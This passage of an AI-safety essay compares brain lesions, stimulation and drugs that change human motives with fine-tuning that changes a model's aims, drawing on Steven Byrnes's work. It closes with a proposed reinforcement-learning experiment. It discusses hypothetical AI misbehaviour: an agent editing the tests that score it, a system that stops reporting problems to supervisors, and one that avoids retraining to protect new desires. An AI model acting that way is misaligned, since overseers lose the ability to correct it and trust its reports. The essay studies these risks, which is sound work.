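The medical cases are a guide to artificial networks only if brains and networks come to want things in a similar way. Steven Byrnes, who moved from physics to AI safety research, thinks that future AI may learn much as the brain does. His online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies the rewards it learns from. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as broadly capable as a person.)

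### A learning part and a steering part

The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It produces useless output early in life, and experience gradually adjusts it, much as training adjusts the parameters of an artificial network. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine how it works. It sends the reward signals that shape learning. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, squirrels and people learn by similar methods, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a person's rewards gaining status.

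The steering part has no access to concepts such as debt or soy sauce. It relies on its own simple sensory circuits, like one in mice that makes the animal run when a dark shape expands overhead. Even so, Byrnes holds that every motive ultimately comes from the steering part. A wish to get out of debt, for example, comes from innate drives combined with what a person has learned about money.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes that run side by side. One updates beliefs without changing desires, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates desires, as when someone enjoys a new activity and then wants to do it again.

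The model is still a hypothesis. A researcher who proposed a related idea in 2016 endorses it in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, but others put more weight on what people learn. Shard theory describes a person's values as many separate desires, each active in particular situations. Quintin Pope, one of its main proponents, agreed in a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that prediction and reward drive most human learning. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) instead treats values mainly as verbal concepts that the cortex learns, with reward tying them to behavior.

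### If the reward signal changes

In Byrnes's model, a change to the steering part should alter some desires at once. For example, when people feel sick, the thought of eating cake becomes unpleasant, although they know as much about cake as before. Other desires should change slowly, through experience. The steering part works with tastes, pain and bodily states, so changing it could not directly make someone want to play slot machines. The person would first have to play them while the reward signal was abnormal.

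The salt-starved rats fit the prediction of an immediate change, because they suddenly approached a lever they had avoided. Many Parkinson's patients fit the prediction of a slow change. Dopamine drugs act on pathways that carry reward signals, the patients' compulsions involve ordinary rewards, and some of these compulsions last for years after the patient stops the drug.

The man who took up Johnny Cash fits less well. He went back to his old favorites when the stimulation stopped, even though he had listened to nothing else during it, which should have given the songs a lasting learned value. Learning during a disturbance evidently doesn't always leave a lasting desire.

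The Italian pediatrician's tumor pressed on his hypothalamus, which belongs to the steering part of the brain in Byrnes's model. Byrnes says this part produces innate responses to potential mates, so the tumor might have caused a new sexual attraction by changing those responses. But if the pressure had only shut down the circuit that produces them, it should have reduced the man's attraction to adults. To redirect that attraction toward children, the tumor would have had to make the circuit respond to the wrong cues or disable another circuit that normally prevents attraction to children.

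Byrnes also offers an explanation for mania in *“Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality*. He suggests that the brain scores each thought as it arises, keeping those with positive scores and discarding the rest. If something pushed every score upward, almost any plan that came to mind would seem excellent, and the person would act on it.

This differs from the raised-wanting view, in which every value is multiplied. In the toy model, adding 1.5 to every option has the same effect as cutting restraint from 2 to 0.5. A large enough bonus would also make someone pursue a thing of no value. With a bonus of 3, for example, its score is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1. That might explain why the man whom Coutinho and colleagues filmed paced the room and squatted in a corner, neither of which is obviously rewarding.

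But pursuits of this kind should be short-lived. Byrnes notes that in the accounts he has read, manic people drop one idea as soon as they have another. The patient who was absorbed in reading about Parkinson's disease had a much steadier aim, which fits better with stronger wanting. Byrnes calls his account speculative and says he is far from an expert on mental illness.

### If the damage is in the learning part

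Damage to learned values should usually remove or weaken desires. A desire for a particular thing depends on many connections that experience has adjusted together, and random damage is much more likely to break such a pattern than to create a new one. The smokers who lost their addiction after a brain lesion fit this prediction, if the lesions were the cause.

Losing the amygdala has a similar effect. *absurd adventure and amygdalectomy* is a patient's account of their 2024 surgery, which removed a fist-sized tumor, the right amygdala and a large piece of the temporal lobe. The patient can no longer feel fear or disgust, and describes no new aim in their place.

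Byrnes cites a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions, to show that people can be generally intelligent with very different innate drives. But he places the amygdala in the learning part, so her case suggests that damage to that part can also change what motivates a person, even if the innate rewards are intact. This fits his model if the amygdala helps connect learned concepts to innate reactions, but it means doctors cannot infer from a changed motive that the steering part is damaged.

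If damage impairs planning, the person should keep the same desires but act on them with less regard for the consequences. This fits the patients who stole umbrellas or postcards and also offended sexually. In Byrnes's model, people hold back largely because what they expect to happen feels unpleasant, so restraint could fail either because they don't foresee the consequences or because they foresee them and aren't moved by them.

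The schoolteacher seems to have had the latter problem, since he kept propositioning people even though he dreaded prison. Edge's *Caring Machines* describes a more general version in a patient called Elliott, who kept his intelligence but could no longer use it to make decisions. Elliott may be the same man as EVR.

The schoolteacher's tumor was in the orbitofrontal cortex, which belongs to the learning part. If the tumor had caused him to learn a new value over many months, he should have kept that value for at least a while after the operation. His urges apparently went away soon after surgery, so the tumor was probably distorting how his brain evaluated things while it was present, rather than causing his brain to store a new desire. The drugs that lowered his sexual drive weaken this inference.

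### Why the cases might carry over

Most of the people Byrnes gives as examples of unusual drives have had them for a long time. The medical cases show that motives can also change in adulthood while knowledge and skill survive. Patients who began to gamble on dopamine drugs could still use money and hide their losses. A model trained on insecure code can likewise keep writing fluent, coherent answers. So an AI system's competence is not evidence that its aims have stayed the same, and its motives have to be tested separately from its abilities.

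A small physical change can also have a large effect on motives. If current from an electrode reaches tissue within 3 millimeters, it covers about 0.1 milliliters, less than a ten-thousandth of the brain. Yet moving the current to a neighboring contact can start or stop a mania. The volume understates how much of the brain is affected, because the current's effects also travel along fibers to distant regions. But the example shows why a developer can't assume that updating a few parameters will have a minor effect.

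The most worrying similarity is that a changed agent may not object to the change. People normally protect their existing desires. Byrnes, for example, avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?* similarly explains that many people are reluctant to stimulate their own reward circuits because their values lead them to avoid experiences that would replace those values.

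A patient doesn't choose the desires that a tumor causes, and a model has no such choice in fine-tuning. The new desires then affect whether the patient wants treatment. The factory supervisor refused an adjustment to his stimulator, and the New York patient refused intravenous treatment. If an artificial system acquired an unwanted aim, its developers could not count on it to ask for a correction.

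But some patients do object. The schoolteacher told doctors that he was afraid of what he might do. The writer who lost an amygdala warns readers about gruesome details, explaining that someone without disgust is a poor judge of such details. The writer sensibly uses intact knowledge to make up for a missing feeling, and an AI system that knew its judgment had changed could in principle do the same.

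### Why they might not

The tumors were substantial changes to the brain. A hen's egg has a volume of about 55 milliliters and an adult brain about 1,300, so an egg-sized tumor has roughly 4% of the brain's volume, and it presses on much more. The smallest update that caused emergent misalignment was far smaller in proportion to its model, so electrodes and drugs are better comparisons than tumors, though a dopamine drug reaches the whole brain.

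Evolution also gave people drives for food, sex and status, which brain damage can release or strengthen. A language model has no such evolved drives, but fine-tuning may bring out characters that it learned from text. The kinds of desires that appear in patients are therefore a poor guide to what a model will pursue.

Most brain lesions cause deficits such as weakness, forgetfulness or apathy, and new pursuits are much rarer. A tumor's growth is not guided by its effects on behavior, whereas fine-tuning calculates each update to make particular outputs more likely. A lesion is more like the random directions that Nadaf added to a model's activity, which did not change its alignment. If anything, the rarity of new desires after brain damage makes artificial networks look safer than they are, because developers routinely make the kind of targeted change that a tumor could produce only by luck.

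The most direct objection to Byrnes's model is that current language models have no separate steering part. Pope replied in the AXRP interview that brains and language models still learn in similar ways. In his view, both get most of their abilities by learning to predict what comes next, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then directs those abilities. He also mentioned research that uses human preferences throughout pretraining, which makes language models more like brains, whose reward circuits are active throughout life.

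Even if reward shapes both people and language models, its role after training is different. The steering part of a person's brain never stops sending signals. Developers use a scoring program to train a typical language model, but once they release the model with fixed parameters, a bug in that program can no longer affect it. Damage to the hypothalamus therefore has no close equivalent in such a model. Pope also warns that deep learning is very hard to understand by analogy, including analogy to human learning.

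### Patients and models compared

| Feature | Patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Often good when doctors can remove the cause, but some compulsions, beliefs and manias last | Complete if developers restore a saved copy; further training may leave traces |
| Breadth of the change | Usually several kinds of behavior, occasionally one new taste | From one narrow habit to harmful answers on many subjects |
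| Preserved knowledge | Often good after a local lesion or stimulation, poor in dementia | Usually good, with some loss of coherence |
| Insight into the change | Ranges from fear of the new urges to complete denial | Uncertain, because a model's account of itself may be wrong |

The clearest difference is that developers can restore a model from a copy saved before its desires changed, which has no memories or habits from after the change. Doctors cannot restore a brain to an earlier state, so a patient who recovers still has the memories and habits of the illness. Saved copies help only if developers notice the change and know which copy came before it.

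Insight is the hardest feature to compare. Pope says that ChatGPT's explanations of how it thinks are often completely wrong, although they still provide some evidence. He is also skeptical of human introspection, because it shows people their present thoughts but not the learning that produced them. A patient may know that he wants to gamble without knowing that his medication is involved. Even good insight may be of little use to others if the patient hides it, as the schoolteacher at first hid the new tendencies he had noticed. *A devilish tumor*, a teaching exercise on his case, asks how far he could have averted his behavior once he noticed them.

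### Brief disturbances in a system that keeps learning

The comparison is closer for a system that keeps learning after release. Byrnes expects AGI, like people, to need this ability. A temporary fault in such a system's reward could shape its desires, and those desires might remain after someone fixed the fault.

A simple learning rule shows when that would happen. Each time the system tries an activity, it moves the activity's stored value a tenth of the way toward the reward it receives:

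new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Suppose an activity normally gives a reward of 0 and has a learned value of 0. A fault then raises the reward to 10 for the next 20 tries, and the learned value rises to 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8. Once the fault is gone, each try multiplies the value by 0.9, so it falls below 1 after 21 tries, about as many as the system took to learn it.

So a brief disturbance doesn't have to do lasting damage, as long as the system keeps trying the activity and keeps learning. Several things could prevent this recovery.

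The developers might switch off the learning at the wrong time. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers stopping or limiting updates to an AI's desires, because a system that learns its reward too well will exploit every flaw in it. But the system would then keep whatever desires it had when the updates stopped. In the example, it could keep assigning a value of 8.8 to something worthless.

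The system's own expectations might also become part of its reward. Byrnes gives the example of fear of spiders. The thought of a spider causes a strong bodily reaction, which seems to confirm that spiders are frightening, so thousands of harmless spiders may not cure the fear. Suppose that after the fault is fixed, the activity brings no outside reward, but the system's expectation supplies a reward equal to 90% of the stored value. Each try then lowers the value by only 1%, so the value takes about 217 tries to fall below 1, ten times as many as before.

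False dislikes could last even longer. If a fault briefly punished the system for reporting problems to its supervisors, it might stop reporting them and so never learn that the punishment had ended. A false like would be easier to correct, because the system would keep returning to the activity and could learn that it was no longer rewarded. A brief fault may therefore be more likely to remove a motive than to create one.

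The disturbance might also lead the system to a real reward. For example, a fault might briefly reward a programming agent for running unusual commands, and while running them the agent might discover how to edit the tests that score its work. Fixing the fault wouldn't help, because editing the tests would still earn a high score.

Finally, a capable system might protect its new desires. Byrnes describes a man in a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content, because he would then abandon the campaign. A system with aims about the distant future would have the same reason to avoid retraining. Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome how their desires change with age. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he also worries that desires for particular outcomes may eventually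 crowd out desires to be honest or helpful. A fault that briefly strengthened a desire for a particular outcome could make that happen sooner.

### An experiment on a reinforcement learner

Researchers could test these possibilities in a simulated maze. The agent would plan ahead and score its plans partly by the current reward settings and partly by learned values, so that a change in reward could have both immediate and lasting effects. Researchers would train it by rewarding it for collecting several kinds of objects but not a few other kinds, then make many identical copies of the trained agent.

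Each copy would then go through a short disturbance. The researchers would triple all rewards for some copies. For others, they would add a fixed bonus whenever the agent touched any object, including the worthless ones. Half of the copies in each group would keep learning during the disturbance, and the other half would have frozen parameters. The worthless objects nearby would also vary, so one copy might see mostly blue cubes and another mostly red balls.

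Once the reward was back to normal, the researchers would put the copies in unfamiliar mazes, with learning turned off, and measure how far each would detour to reach a blue cube or a red ball. They would also check that the copies still planned good routes, to make sure the disturbance had not simply made them worse at the task.

The frozen copies should return to normal at once, so any pursuit that remained only in the other copies would come from learning. Multiplying the rewards should not create an interest in worthless objects, but the bonus might. If each copy now sought the kind of object it had seen, blue cubes for some and red balls for others, then a general disturbance would have produced a specific new desire whose object depended on what the copy had seen. The Johnny Cash case suggests this explanation, but one patient cannot confirm it.

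To measure how long such a desire lasts, the researchers would turn learning back on and count the encounters needed to extinguish it. They should test some copies that can avoid the object, some that cannot, and some for which the object leads to a real reward that the agent had not found before. If the desire faded after about as many encounters as the disturbance had lasted, as in the simple calculation, a brief fault would be a fairly minor problem for a system that kept learning. If it lasted far longer, developers would have to check the system's aims after every fault, even one they had already fixed.
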